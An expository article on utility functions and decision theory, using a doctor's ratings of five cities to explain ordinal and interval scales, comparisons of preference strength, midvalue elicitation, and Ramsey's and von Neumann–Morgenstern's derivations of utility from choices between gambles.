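# Modelling Subjective Value Judgements as a Function: Utility Functions and Decision Theory

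## What it means to put value judgements into a function

People judge some things good, some better than others, and some much better. A value function, or utility function, assigns each thing a number so that the numbers reflect these judgements. Economists use such functions to model what consumers buy, and philosophers use them to define rational choice. Decision analysts, who advise organisations on hard choices, build them by interviewing people, sometimes on a large scale. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) mentions a team that scored 43 proposed systems for the US Air Force using a function with 134 attributes.

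Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain, as the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recount. The economist Vilfredo Pareto then objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with judgements of more and less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this argument made preference the fundamental notion in place of pleasure. In modern usage, utility represents a person's preferences rather than explaining them, so Boston gets a higher number than Chicago because she prefers Boston.

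### Good, better, and better by more

A new medical doctor has offers of assistant professorships in five cities. An analyst asks her to rank the cities as places to live, then score them from 0 for her least favourite to 100 for her favourite. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Smith and Dyer take this case from a 1986 textbook by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. It is a small example, but it shows most of what can go right or wrong when judgements are turned into numbers.

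The doctor might make three kinds of value judgement, each carrying different information. "Boston is good" concerns one city. "Boston is better than Los Angeles" compares two. "Going from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than going from Ann Arbor to Chicago" compares two gaps. A ranking does not show whether she thinks any of the cities is good, because she could rank all five even if she disliked them all. And if she calls both Boston and Los Angeles good, we still do not know which she prefers. To get from a ranking to a judgement that a city is good, an analyst needs a neutral point. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa proposed taking that point from states of affairs that are neither better nor worse than their absence.

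Comparisons of improvements express strength of preference, or how much better one option is than another. They are the most disputed of these judgements. The economist Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to make such a comparison he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant", a remark that Smith and Dyer quote in setting out the doubts. The worry is that no choice corresponds to the comparison. If the doctor could pick any of the five cities and took San Francisco, she would show that she puts it first, but not by how much. Dyer replies that in practice people are quite willing to compare improvements, even with no money involved. That is some evidence that the question makes sense to them, but an analyst still has to check that their answers are consistent with one another.

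### Whose judgement, and in what respect

The doctor scores each city on location alone, which includes the climate, the culture and how near her family and friends are, but not salary or prestige. She could therefore score San Francisco 100 and still accept the job in Chicago without contradicting herself.

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes partial from total evaluations. A partial evaluation ranks options by a specific criterion, while a total evaluation ranks them by every consideration the agent thinks relevant. In his example, Margaret Thatcher might object to government provision of health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To reach a total ranking, she has to settle that conflict herself. Hausman also distinguishes comparisons of enjoyment, the sense in which his dog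 Itzhak prefers ground beef to dry food. Enjoyment can be one consideration in a total evaluation, but a politician who backs a policy is usually not reporting what she enjoys. He argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total evaluations, though others tie preference more closely to choice.

A function can represent either sort of judgement. The analyst needs to know which sort it represents, because a function built from partial judgements cannot by itself determine which job the doctor should take.

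Both sorts are subjective, which in this literature means that the judgement belongs to someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, a preference belongs to an agent, either a person or a group, whereas "x is better than y" can also be an impersonal statement that belongs to nobody. A subjective preference need not be selfish. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a mother who knowingly takes on hardships for her children and a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. A function that represents what these women want will give the higher number to the sacrifice. A view that someone has tested for twenty years is also as subjective, in this sense, as a passing fancy. A judgement can be subjective whether or not there is also a fact about which city is better, and someone who believes in such facts can still ask for the doctor's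 judgement and think it mistaken.

### From judgements to a ranking

A function assigns exactly one output to each member of a set, called its domain. The domain of the doctor's function is five cities and its outputs are numbers. Seattle is not one of the five, so the function assigns it no number.

The choice of domain can affect the ranking. Economists commonly take the options to be bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to be propositions, that is, ways things might be. The difference matters when someone compares a batch of wood with a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter, so either good could rank higher until the description of the options includes what she will get out of them.

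An agent's preference relation over a domain is the set of her comparisons of the form "x is at least as good as y". She strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. She is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

Theorists usually impose two conditions on this relation:

- Completeness: for every two options x and y, either x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both.
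- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

For the doctor, completeness means that she has a view on all ten pairs of cities. Transitivity means that, since she ranks San Francisco above Boston and Boston above Los Angeles, she also ranks San Francisco above Los Angeles. Both conditions are easy to meet with five cities, but either can fail in other cases. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which makes her preferences incomplete. Transitivity can fail for someone who likes unsweetened coffee and is offered a thousand cups, the first without sugar and each of the rest with one grain more than the cup before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers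 the first cup to the thousandth.

When the number of options is finite and the relation is complete and transitive, a function exists that gives higher numbers to better options and equal numbers to equally good ones. No such function exists if the relation is incomplete or intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives this result as its first theorem.

### Representation and uniqueness

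That theorem follows a pattern found throughout measurement theory. The theorist begins with comparisons that contain no numbers, such as "this rod is longer than that one" or "this city is better than that one", and writes down conditions on them. A representation theorem then proves that if the comparisons meet the conditions, some numerical function matches them. A uniqueness theorem identifies which other functions match them equally well. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) treats these as the two fundamental problems of measurement, and *Representational Measurement Theory* (Luce and Suppes) organises the field in the same way. The uniqueness theorem is needed to interpret the numbers, because only the features shared by all the matching functions carry information about the judgements, while the rest depend on how somebody chose to write the numbers down.

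Length shows the pattern at its clearest. Put two rods side by side and you can see which is longer. Lay them end to end and you have a new, longer rod. Write a ∘ b for rods a and b laid end to end, and f for the function that assigns lengths. A good assignment has to satisfy

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b, and

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

Luce and Suppes list conditions that guarantee such an f. Most of them can be tested with rods. For example, joining rods in a different order does not change their total length, and adding the same length to two rods does not change which is longer. No finite test can establish another of the conditions, that enough copies of any rod, however short, will match any other rod, however long. This condition is why we can measure with a ruler, which is marked off in copies of one small length laid end to end.

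When f measures length, we can choose the unit but not the zero. Suppose two rods measure 2 and 3 metres and together make 5. Multiplying every length by 100 converts metres to centimetres, and the lengths still add up, since 200 and 300 make 500. If we instead add 1 to every length, they no longer add up, because the rods get 3 and 4 while the joined rod gets 6. Length is therefore a ratio scale, on which it is meaningful to say that 12 metres is twice 6.

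Temperature in degrees Celsius is measured on an interval scale, which means that the unit and the zero can both be chosen freely. Sixty degrees is not twice as hot as thirty, because the ratio depends on where the zero is placed. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86. Ratios of differences are still meaningful, because they stay the same when the scale changes. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit each is a rise of 18 degrees. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because its zero is not arbitrary.

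Ordinal scales are even weaker and show only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest. Changing the top score from 10 to 50 would lose no information, because the scale doesn't measure how much harder a 10 is than a 9.

Comparisons of improvements can support an interval scale, which a bare ranking cannot, because improvements can be added together. Going from Ann Arbor to Chicago and then from Chicago to Los Angeles amounts to going from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles, and in the doctor's scores 15 and 25 make 40. The cities themselves cannot be joined end to end as rods can, and this difference once seemed to rule out measuring value judgements. The physicist Norman Campbell raised this kind of objection to measuring sensations, and he concluded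 that their order did not by itself justify talk of sums and ratios.

Philosophers still disagree about whether theorems of this kind capture what measurement is. Rizza (2025) argues that recent assessments of measurement theory have separated it from the scientific enquiry that gives it its purpose.

### Which features of the doctor's numbers mean anything

The table sets the doctor's own scores, v, beside three other assignments.

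| City | v | 2v + 10 | v²/100 | Two scores nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 100 | 210 | 100 | 100 |
| Boston | 60 | 130 | 36 | 61 |
| Los Angeles | 40 | 90 | 16 | 39 |
| Chicago | 15 | 40 | 2.25 | 15 |
| Ann Arbor | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All four columns put the cities in the same order. If the doctor had given just a ranking, all four would represent it equally well, and the 60 for Boston would mean only that Boston ranks second.

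She gave more than a ranking. On her scores, going from Chicago to Boston (45 points) is a bigger improvement than going from Boston to San Francisco (40 points). In the squared column, the first move gains 33.75 points and the second gains 64, so the column misrepresents her judgement. Averages are distorted too. Boston and Los Angeles average 50 on her scores, as do San Francisco and Ann Arbor, but in the squared column the averages are 26 and 50. When numbers carry only an order, their sums and averages depend on the arbitrary choice of which numbers to use.

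The column 2v + 10 doubles every gap between scores, so it preserves every comparison of improvements. Ann Arbor's 0 does not mean that the city is worthless to her, since the city's score of 10 in the new column would have served just as well. Boston's 60 and Los Angeles's 40 do not mean that Boston is one and a half times as good, because the ratio in the new column is about 1.44. We also cannot tell from either column whether she would call any of the cities good.

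The doctor's comparisons do not settle whether Boston lies 60 or 61 per cent of the way up the scale. In the last column, Boston's score rises to 61 and Los Angeles's falls to 39, but every comparison between two cities, or between two improvements, comes out as before, including ties. This column is not a rescaling of the first, because San Francisco and Ann Arbor keep their scores. Her scores therefore do not form an interval scale, which would be fixed except for its zero and unit. Smith and Dyer give an interval scale as the general rule for functions that represent both the order of options and the order of improvements, but five cities are too few for that rule to hold.

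To settle the exact spacing of the scores, an analyst needs a richer set of options. If the options vary continuously, as salaries do, she can ask the doctor which salary lies halfway in value between the lowest and the highest, then find the halfway point of each half, and so on until the scores can no longer be adjusted. Cities don't vary that finely, so the exact spacing of the five scores rests partly on the numbers the doctor named, and not only on the comparisons she would endorse.

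The scores also do not allow comparisons between people. A second doctor might have the same five scores but find San Francisco barely tolerable and the other four cities worse. Each doctor's scale runs from her least liked city to her favourite, and it does not show whether the gap between them is larger for one doctor than for the other.

### Four functions that go by the name of utility

Writers apply the word "utility" to functions built from different kinds of judgement. An ordinal utility function needs only a ranking. The doctor's v is a measurable value function, which also needs comparisons of improvements but doesn't involve gambles.

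An expected-utility function, u, comes from preferences between gambles. The analyst might describe a gamble that sends the doctor to either San Francisco or Ann Arbor, and ask what chance of San Francisco would make it as attractive to her as Boston for certain. If she answered 70 per cent, Boston's value would be 70 under u, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 60 under v. The definitions of the two functions don't require them to agree.

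The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's desirability function, Des, applies to propositions, including propositions about what the agent herself will do. The value of a proposition is an average of the values of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Suppose Des assigns 100 to living in San Francisco and 40 to living in Los Angeles. If the doctor could end up in California only by living in one of these cities, and she thinks San Francisco is three times as likely, then Des assigns "I will live in California" a value of ¾ × 100 + ¼ × 40 = 85.

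| Function | Input it needs | What its numbers show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility | A complete and transitive ranking of the options | Order only |
| Measurable value function, v | The ranking, plus a ranking of improvements from one option to another | Order and, on a rich enough domain, ratios of differences |
| Expected-utility function, u | Preferences between gambles with known chances | Which gambles the agent prefers, by their probability-weighted averages |
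| Desirability function, Des | Preferences between propositions, including acts | The value of each proposition, averaged over the ways it could be true |

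## Turning rankings and comparisons of difference into numbers

### A proof by counting

The doctor's ranking of the five cities is complete and transitive, so some function represents it. We can build one by counting. We write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y" and define U(x) as the number of options y for which x ≽ y, including x itself. San Francisco gets 5, Boston 4, Los Angeles 3, Chicago 2 and Ann Arbor 1. If she were indifferent between Boston and Los Angeles, each would be at least as good as the other, and both would get 4.

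In symbols, the theorem for finitely many options is that a function U with

U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y

exists if and only if ≽ is complete and transitive. To see that counting always works, suppose first that x ≽ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count cannot be lower than y's. Now suppose that x is not at least as good as y. By completeness y ≽ x, so y's count takes in everything that x's count does. It also takes in y itself, which x's count leaves out, so it is strictly higher. The other half of the theorem is quicker. Of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, and "at least as great" is transitive, so a ranking that numbers mirror has to be complete and transitive as well.

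Counting fails on infinite domains, because an option may be at least as good as infinitely many others. If the options can be listed, even in an endless list, a weighted count still works. The first option on the list counts for ½, the second for ¼, the third for ⅛, and so on, so no total exceeds 1. But no list contains every point on a continuous scale of salaries. Luce and Narens (1981) state the general condition: the domain must contain a listable set of options that is dense in the ranking. This means that whenever one option is better than another, some member of the set lies between them or is level with one of them. Salaries meet this condition, because an amount that can be written as a fraction lies between any two different salaries, and all such fractions can be listed.

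Density is awkward to check, but Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that continuity is enough on the domains economists usually work with. A ranking is continuous if, whenever x is better than y, anything close enough to x is better than anything close enough to y. Suppose someone is ranking all possible bundles of bread and wine and always wants more of both. To find the utility of a given bundle, we can start with nothing and add bread and wine in equal amounts until the mixture is exactly as good as the bundle. Continuity guarantees that such a mixture exists, because without it the mixtures could jump from worse than the bundle to better. The amount of bread in the mixture can then serve as the bundle's utility. If someone instead puts bread first and considers wine only to break ties, their ranking is not continuous, and no function represents it.

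### What an order leaves open

If U represents a ranking, the functions that represent the same ranking are exactly the strictly increasing transformations of U. Averages of the counting numbers are therefore as arbitrary as averages of the doctor's squared scores. Boston and Chicago average 3, and so do San Francisco and Ann Arbor, but raising San Francisco from 5 to 10 keeps the order and raises the second average to 5.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is why we can't use ordinal numbers to rank gambles by their expected utility.

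It is especially easy to read too much into the counting numbers because they look evenly spaced, but the doctor never suggested that the steps between options were equal. The Borda count, a voting rule, uses numbers of this kind. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) points out that treating Borda scores as measuring more than order assumes that each step down a voter's list is equally large.

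Slopes, like averages, depend on which function we choose to represent a ranking. Let m be an amount of money. The functions √m, m and m² all rank larger amounts above smaller ones, but the first gets flatter as m grows, the second rises steadily and the third gets steeper. "Each extra dollar is worth less than the one before" is therefore true of √m and false of the other two. Luce and Narens conclude that ordinal scales are far too weak to be useful for measurement. But Caldini (2023) recounts in *On the notion of measurable utility* that Pareto's followers in economics replaced the worth of an extra unit with a rate of exchange, the amount of wine someone would give up for a little more bread. That rate is the same for every function that represents the ranking, and it was enough for a theory of consumer demand.

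### What counts as an option

The theorem applies to a single ranking, but people's rankings shift with their circumstances. In Hausman's example, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, has an upset stomach, is on a diet, or is wearing a good suit that two scoops might drip on. So Jack has no settled ranking of "one scoop" and "two scoops" for a function to represent. He could instead rank whole situations, such as two states of the world that differ only in how many scoops he eats. Hausman regards this as an idealisation, since nobody thinks about options in such detail. In practice, an analyst describes the options only finely enough to capture the differences that matter to the problem.

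A person's choice between two options can depend on what else is on offer. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest who can have a small or a medium slice of cake takes the small one. When there is also a large slice, she takes the medium. No single ranking of the three slices fits both choices, because the first choice puts small above medium and the second does the reverse. She chooses this way because she thinks it is good manners never to take the largest slice. If we describe her options as "the largest slice", "the second-largest slice" and so on, her choices fit one ranking.

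The philosopher John Broome saw that this kind of repair can be too easy. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. No function can represent these preferences, because they form a cycle. But the cycle disappears if we split staying at home into "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains". Maurice can then rank the first of these at the top, followed by Rome, mountaineering and the second.

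The trick works on any pattern of choices between pairs if each option is described as "x, when the alternative was y". Each option then appears in only one choice, so no two choices can conflict, and a function that assigns 1 to every option the agent chose and 0 to every option she rejected fits them all. The emptiness problem is that transitivity then rules out nothing she might do.

Broome's answer was to count two outcomes as separate options only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may split staying at home into two options if, say, it is cowardly to turn down the mountains and merely lazy to turn down Rome. He may not split it just to keep his cyclic preferences from violating transitivity. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable before transitivity can constrain any of them, and many decision theorists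 had hoped to judge preferences by their consistency alone. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) disputes this conclusion, arguing that the standard theory starts from a description that already captures everything relevant to the agent, and that the theory does not address whether the description is legitimate. Baccelli and Mongin doubt the value of principles like Broome's for another reason. They think redescriptions tend to prove very little, whether or not a principle licenses them, and that in Sen's case redescription preserves the condition on choice only trivially.

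One can also accept that the bare theory is nearly empty, use it to organise someone's judgements, and derive testable claims from assumptions about the utility function. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a response to Baccelli and Mongin, favours keeping the rule for expected utility simple and putting the constraints on the utility function. In the cake example, we might assume that the guest cares only about the size of her slice and about not taking the largest. We would then predict that she will take the second-largest of four slices, and that prediction could be wrong.

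The emptiness problem is most serious when choices are the only evidence, because an observer can describe the options afterwards in a way that fits any choice. An analyst who interviews people can first agree with them on the list of options. If the doctor accepts five cities as the options, judged on location alone, and then ranks three of them in a circle, she has broken transitivity. She might reply that Boston when San Francisco is available is a different option from Boston when it isn't, but she would have to explain how they differ.

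### Comparing improvements

A ranking already settles some comparisons of improvements. Going from Ann Arbor to San Francisco must be a bigger improvement than going from Boston to San Francisco, whatever numbers we choose, as long as higher-ranked cities get higher numbers, because the first move includes the second. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, draws attention to these comparisons, which economists had tended to overlook when they declared utility differences meaningless without more information than a ranking. With five cities there are ten upward moves and 45 pairs of moves to compare. In 25 of the pairs one move includes the other, so the ranking is enough to tell which is bigger. The analyst needs new judgements for the other 20 pairs, in which the moves follow one another (such as Chicago to Boston and Boston to San Francisco), lie apart or partly overlap.

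Write (y → x) for the change from y to x, and

(y → x) ≽* (w → z)

for "the change from y to x is at least as great an improvement as the change from w to z". A measurable value function v represents these judgements if

v(x) − v(y) ≥ v(z) − v(w) exactly when (y → x) ≽* (w → z).

Comparisons of difference also determine the ranking of the options, because x is at least as good as y exactly when moving from y to x is at least as great an improvement as staying at y.

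The economist Ragnar Frisch studied relations of this kind in 1926, and Alt (1936), in *Über die Meßbarkeit des Nutzens*, worked out conditions under which a function represents them. The usual modern reference is a treatise on measurement that David Krantz and colleagues published in 1971. The main conditions are these:

- Order: ≽* is complete and transitive.
- Reversal: if (b → a) ≽* (d → c), then (c → d) ≽* (a → b). The bigger a gain is, the bigger the loss when someone undoes it.
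- Concatenation: if (b → a) ≽* (d → c) and (e → b) ≽* (f → d), then (e → a) ≽* (f → c). When a journey has two stages, and each is at least as great an improvement as the matching stage of another journey, the same goes for the whole.
- Solvability: if (b → a) is a smaller improvement than (e → c) but a greater one than (e → d), then there is an option f for which (e → f) is exactly as great as (b → a). The domain is rich enough to copy an improvement from a new starting point.
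- The Archimedean condition: a series of equal steps, however small, cannot go on for ever without passing any given option.

When the domain satisfies solvability, a function v exists exactly when the other four conditions hold. Baccelli gives a version of this result, due to Köbberling, with a slightly different list. The list can be shorter on a continuous domain. Hosoya (2021), in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory*, finds Alt's conditions too numerous and hard to interpret, and replaces them with three conditions on an ordering of improvements. One is continuity. Another, consistency, links the two kinds of judgement by requiring that x is at least as good as y exactly when, from any starting point, moving to x is at least as great an improvement as moving to y. The third, the crossover axiom, says that two equal improvements stay equal when the start of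 one is swapped with the end of the other. If going from Chicago to Boston were exactly as great an improvement as going from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles, then going from Los Angeles to Boston would have to equal going from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

The method relies heavily on concatenation, which allows improvements to add up. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson called it an "arbitrary restriction" and said there was no reason in advance why anyone's preferences should satisfy it. Baccelli replies that the comparisons settled by a ranking alone already satisfy concatenation, reversal and the Archimedean condition, though they are not complete. This only partly answers Samuelson, because the doctor's new judgements could still violate concatenation when she compares the 20 pairs that her ranking leaves open, and the only way to find out is to ask her.

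### Why only the zero and the unit are free

We start with two options, the second better than the first, and give them the values 0 and 1. If the domain extends far enough, solvability provides a third option that is as far above the second as the second is above the first. Its value must be 2, because equal improvements must get equal differences in value. The next option gets 3, and so on, like the marks on a ruler. The Archimedean condition ensures that the ruler reaches every option. If an option falls between two marks, a ruler with smaller steps locates it more exactly, and on a continuous domain the steps can be as small as we like.

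Once two options have values, the judgements determine the values of the rest. If we had started with 10 and 12 instead of 0 and 1, the third option would have received 14 and the fourth 16. These are the original values doubled, plus 10. In general, if v and v′ represent the same judgements on a rich enough domain, then v′ = av + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

The result is an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius. Caldini points out that thermodynamics later gave temperature an absolute zero, but comparisons of improvements provide no such zero for value.

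### How far five cities go

The doctor's cities do not satisfy solvability. For her, moving from Chicago to Boston is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles and a smaller one than moving from Ann Arbor to Boston, but no move from Ann Arbor to another of the cities is an equal improvement. Her comparisons therefore fix the scores only within limits, which we can calculate.

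Set Ann Arbor at 0 and San Francisco at 100, and let b, l and c be the values of Boston, Los Angeles and Chicago. On her own scores, three of her comparisons are:

- Boston to San Francisco equals Ann Arbor to Los Angeles, so 100 − b = l.
- Chicago to Boston is greater than Boston to San Francisco, so b − c > 100 − b.
- Chicago to Los Angeles is greater than Los Angeles to Boston, so l − c > b − l.

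The first gives b = 100 − l. Substituting this into the other two gives c < 100 − 2l and c < 3l − 100. Since Chicago is better than Ann Arbor, c is above 0, so l must lie between 33⅓ and 50, and b between 50 and 66⅔. The two limits on c meet at l = 40, where both equal 20, so c lies between 0 and 20. Her remaining comparisons add no restrictions. She could have given Boston 51, Los Angeles 49 and Chicago 1 without contradicting any of her comparisons.

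Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, emphasises that a finite list of options can satisfy solvability only if the options are equally spaced. Five cities, for example, would have to score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. He thinks this makes the approach almost useless for finite problems, such as allocating school places or houses. But the approach is still useful if bounds on the scores are enough. The comparisons above establish that Boston's score is at least halfway from Ann Arbor's to San Francisco's, which might be all an analyst needs.

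### Finding the halfway point

With salaries, an analyst can narrow the limits as far as she likes by asking for halfway points in value, which Smith and Dyer call midvalues. Moving from the bottom of a range to its midvalue is exactly as great an improvement as moving from the midvalue to the top. Suppose the doctor's possible salaries run from $100,000 to $300,000, with all else about the job fixed. The analyst gives the lowest salary the value 0 and the highest the value 1, then asks three questions.

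| Range | The doctor's midvalue | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $300,000 | $170,000 | 0.5 |
| $100,000 to $170,000 | $130,000 | 0.25 |
| $170,000 to $300,000 | $225,000 | 0.75 |

Together with the two ends, these invented answers give five points on the function. The analyst can draw a curve through them or keep splitting the ranges. A straight line between the two nearest points would put a salary of $200,000 at about 0.64.

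The analyst can also check the answers for consistency by asking the doctor for the midvalue between $130,000 and $225,000. She should say $170,000, because she has said that the steps from $100,000 to $170,000 and from $170,000 to $300,000 are equal in value, and the steps from $130,000 to $170,000 and from $170,000 to $225,000 are halves of those. If she says $185,000, at least one of her four answers is inconsistent with the others, and the analyst can show her the conflict and let her decide which to change.

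The doctor's halfway point in value was $170,000, below the dollar midpoint of $200,000, so she regards the first $100,000 of extra salary as a bigger improvement than the second. This is now a fact about her judgements, because changing the zero or the unit cannot reverse it, whereas with a ranking alone it depended on which function we picked. More generally, Hosoya proves that a continuous v is concave (it never gets steeper) exactly when, for any two options, going from the first to their midpoint is at least as great an improvement as going from the midpoint to the second. He calls this condition generalised Gossen's first law, after the old principle that each further unit of a good adds less than the last.

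### The objection from choice

An argument supports Machina's doubt about comparisons of improvements. Suppose the doctor always takes the best city on offer. Whether we score the cities with v, with the squares of v, or with the counting numbers in order of preference, the highest-scoring city on any menu is the same. So however many of her choices among cities we recorded, we could not learn from them whether she thinks Chicago to Boston is a bigger improvement than Boston to San Francisco. Offering her exchanges does not help. If she lives in Boston, she cannot accept a move from Ann Arbor to Chicago, and if she could choose between two moves from Boston, she would only have to consider where each one ended. Smith and Dyer report that critics call such judgements "nonoperational" for this reason.

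Even Lionel Robbins, who defended the ordinal approach, admitted that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory* gives the orthodox answer that only the ranking of the pictures shows up in action, and credits it to the economist Oskar Lange. That may be right, but Robbins's report still means something to him. The orthodox answer denies that other people can check it by watching what he buys.

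One response is to look for a choice that does reveal strength of preference. Dyer and Sarin (1981) review the candidates in *Relative Risk Aversion*. One is choices between gambles, though these may also reflect the person's attitude to risk. Another is trade-offs with money. If it would take an extra $30,000 a year to make Chicago as attractive to the doctor as Boston, and an extra $20,000 to make Boston as attractive as San Francisco, we might conclude that going from Chicago to Boston is the bigger improvement. This assumes that a given raise is worth the same to her in every city. If rent in Boston uses up part of it, the two sums are not comparable. To check the assumption, we would have to ask her to compare improvements, which the method was supposed to avoid.

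Gerasimou considers a wider range of measures of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Besides stated judgements and willingness to pay, he lists how quickly people choose, how consistently they choose the same option, how far they will travel for it and how active their brains are as they decide. He also derives a condition that the data must satisfy if choices and one of these measures are to fit a single ordering of preferences by strength. Data can therefore contradict the hypothesis, which answers the objection that it has no empirical content. The weak point is the link between the measure and the judgement. Someone might choose quickly because she finds one option far better, or because she has faced the same choice many times.

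Dyer and Sarin rely on introspection. They treat strength of preference as a basic notion and concede that no one can verify answers about it by observing choices. Researchers can only ask better questions and check whether the answers are consistent, as with the doctor's midvalues. Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. Dyer and Sarin agree that someone who only wants to predict which city the doctor will pick doesn't need v. The economist Maurice Allais, whom Caldini quotes, accepted that a theory of markets needs only rankings, but thought that work on taxation, insurance and social welfare needs more. The absence of a matching choice matters less when the aim is to describe what people judge rather than what they choose, because people do say that some things are "much better" than others.

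Precision is a more serious difficulty. If v is fixed up to its zero and unit, then any two improvements have an exact ratio, say 1.37 to 1. Gerasimou doubts that anyone's feelings are that exact. Following the economist Kaushik Basu, he adds that when v takes every value in a range, it also implies comparisons between differences of differences. He proposes a weaker representation, in which each pair of options gets a number for how strongly the person prefers one to the other, and only the order of those numbers matters. If she prefers a to b and b to c, her preference for a over c must be at least as strong as each of the other two, but it need not be their sum. This suits someone who can say that one improvement is bigger than another but not by how much. However, it gives up the additivity that let us place $170,000 exactly halfway up the doctor's scale.

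## Deriving utility from choices between gambles

The doctor's comparisons of improvements showed only that Boston lay between 50 and 66⅔ on a 100-point scale, and critics complained that no choice corresponds to such comparisons. Gambles help with both problems. An analyst can ask the doctor to choose between Boston for certain and a gamble between San Francisco and Ann Arbor. Chances, unlike cities, vary continuously, so the analyst can adjust the chance of San Francisco until the doctor is indifferent between the two offers. This method requires assumptions about how she weighs chances and whether a city is worth the same to her whatever else happens.

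### An event the doctor does not care about

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to work out both a person's utilities and her degrees of belief from her preferences. The textbook chapter *Preference* explains the method step by step. Ramsey assumed that she ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is.

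The analyst first looks for a proposition N, such as "the number of stars is even", that makes no difference to the doctor. Whatever else she gets, she must be indifferent between getting it with N true and getting it with N false. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. The analyst then offers her two bets on her salary. One pays $300,000 if N is true and $100,000 if it is false, and the other pays the same sums the other way round. If she is indifferent between the bets, and p is her degree of belief in N, then

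p × u($300,000) + (1 − p) × u($100,000) = p × u($100,000) + (1 − p) × u($300,000).

This rearranges to (2p − 1) × (u($300,000) − u($100,000)) = 0. She prefers the higher salary, so the difference in utility is not zero, and p must be ½. If she had thought N more likely true than false, she would have preferred the gamble that pays $300,000 if N is true.

An analyst can use even chances to build a utility scale, starting by assigning $100,000 a utility of 0 and $300,000 a utility of 1. If the doctor finds $150,000 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of $100,000 or $300,000, its utility is ½. If she finds $120,000 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of $100,000 or $150,000, its utility is ¼. When she compared improvements directly, she put the halfway point at $170,000 rather than $150,000, and the two methods need not agree.

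Even chances also turn a comparison of differences into a choice. Suppose the doctor prefers Boston for certain to an even chance of San Francisco or Chicago. Then u(Boston) is greater than ½u(San Francisco) + ½u(Chicago), which is the same as

u(Boston) − u(Chicago) > u(San Francisco) − u(Boston).

No choice among the cities themselves could tell us this.

Once the analyst knows some utilities, she can use them to measure other beliefs. Suppose the doctor is indifferent between $150,000 for certain and a bet that pays $300,000 if it rains tomorrow and $120,000 if it does not. If r is the doctor's degree of belief in rain, then ½ = r × 1 + (1 − r) × ¼, so r is ⅓.

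Ramsey's method needs a neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree ½, and it needs outcomes exactly as good as the gambles. With only five cities, there may be no city as good as an even chance of San Francisco or Ann Arbor. *Preference* points out that it is hard to see why rationality should require either. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* proves a Ramsey-style theorem that does not need neutral propositions.

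### Four conditions on gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. They used gambles with known chances, like those of a fair roulette wheel, so the analyst doesn't have to find out what the agent believes. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the gamble that gives A with chance p and C otherwise, where A and C can be cities or further gambles. The theorem has four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles as well as cities. The other two are:

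- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then for some chance p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

If preferring an option means being disposed to choose it, completeness is almost guaranteed, since anyone who faces two options ends up with one of them. Completeness is a stronger requirement if preferences are judgements, because people may have no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions.

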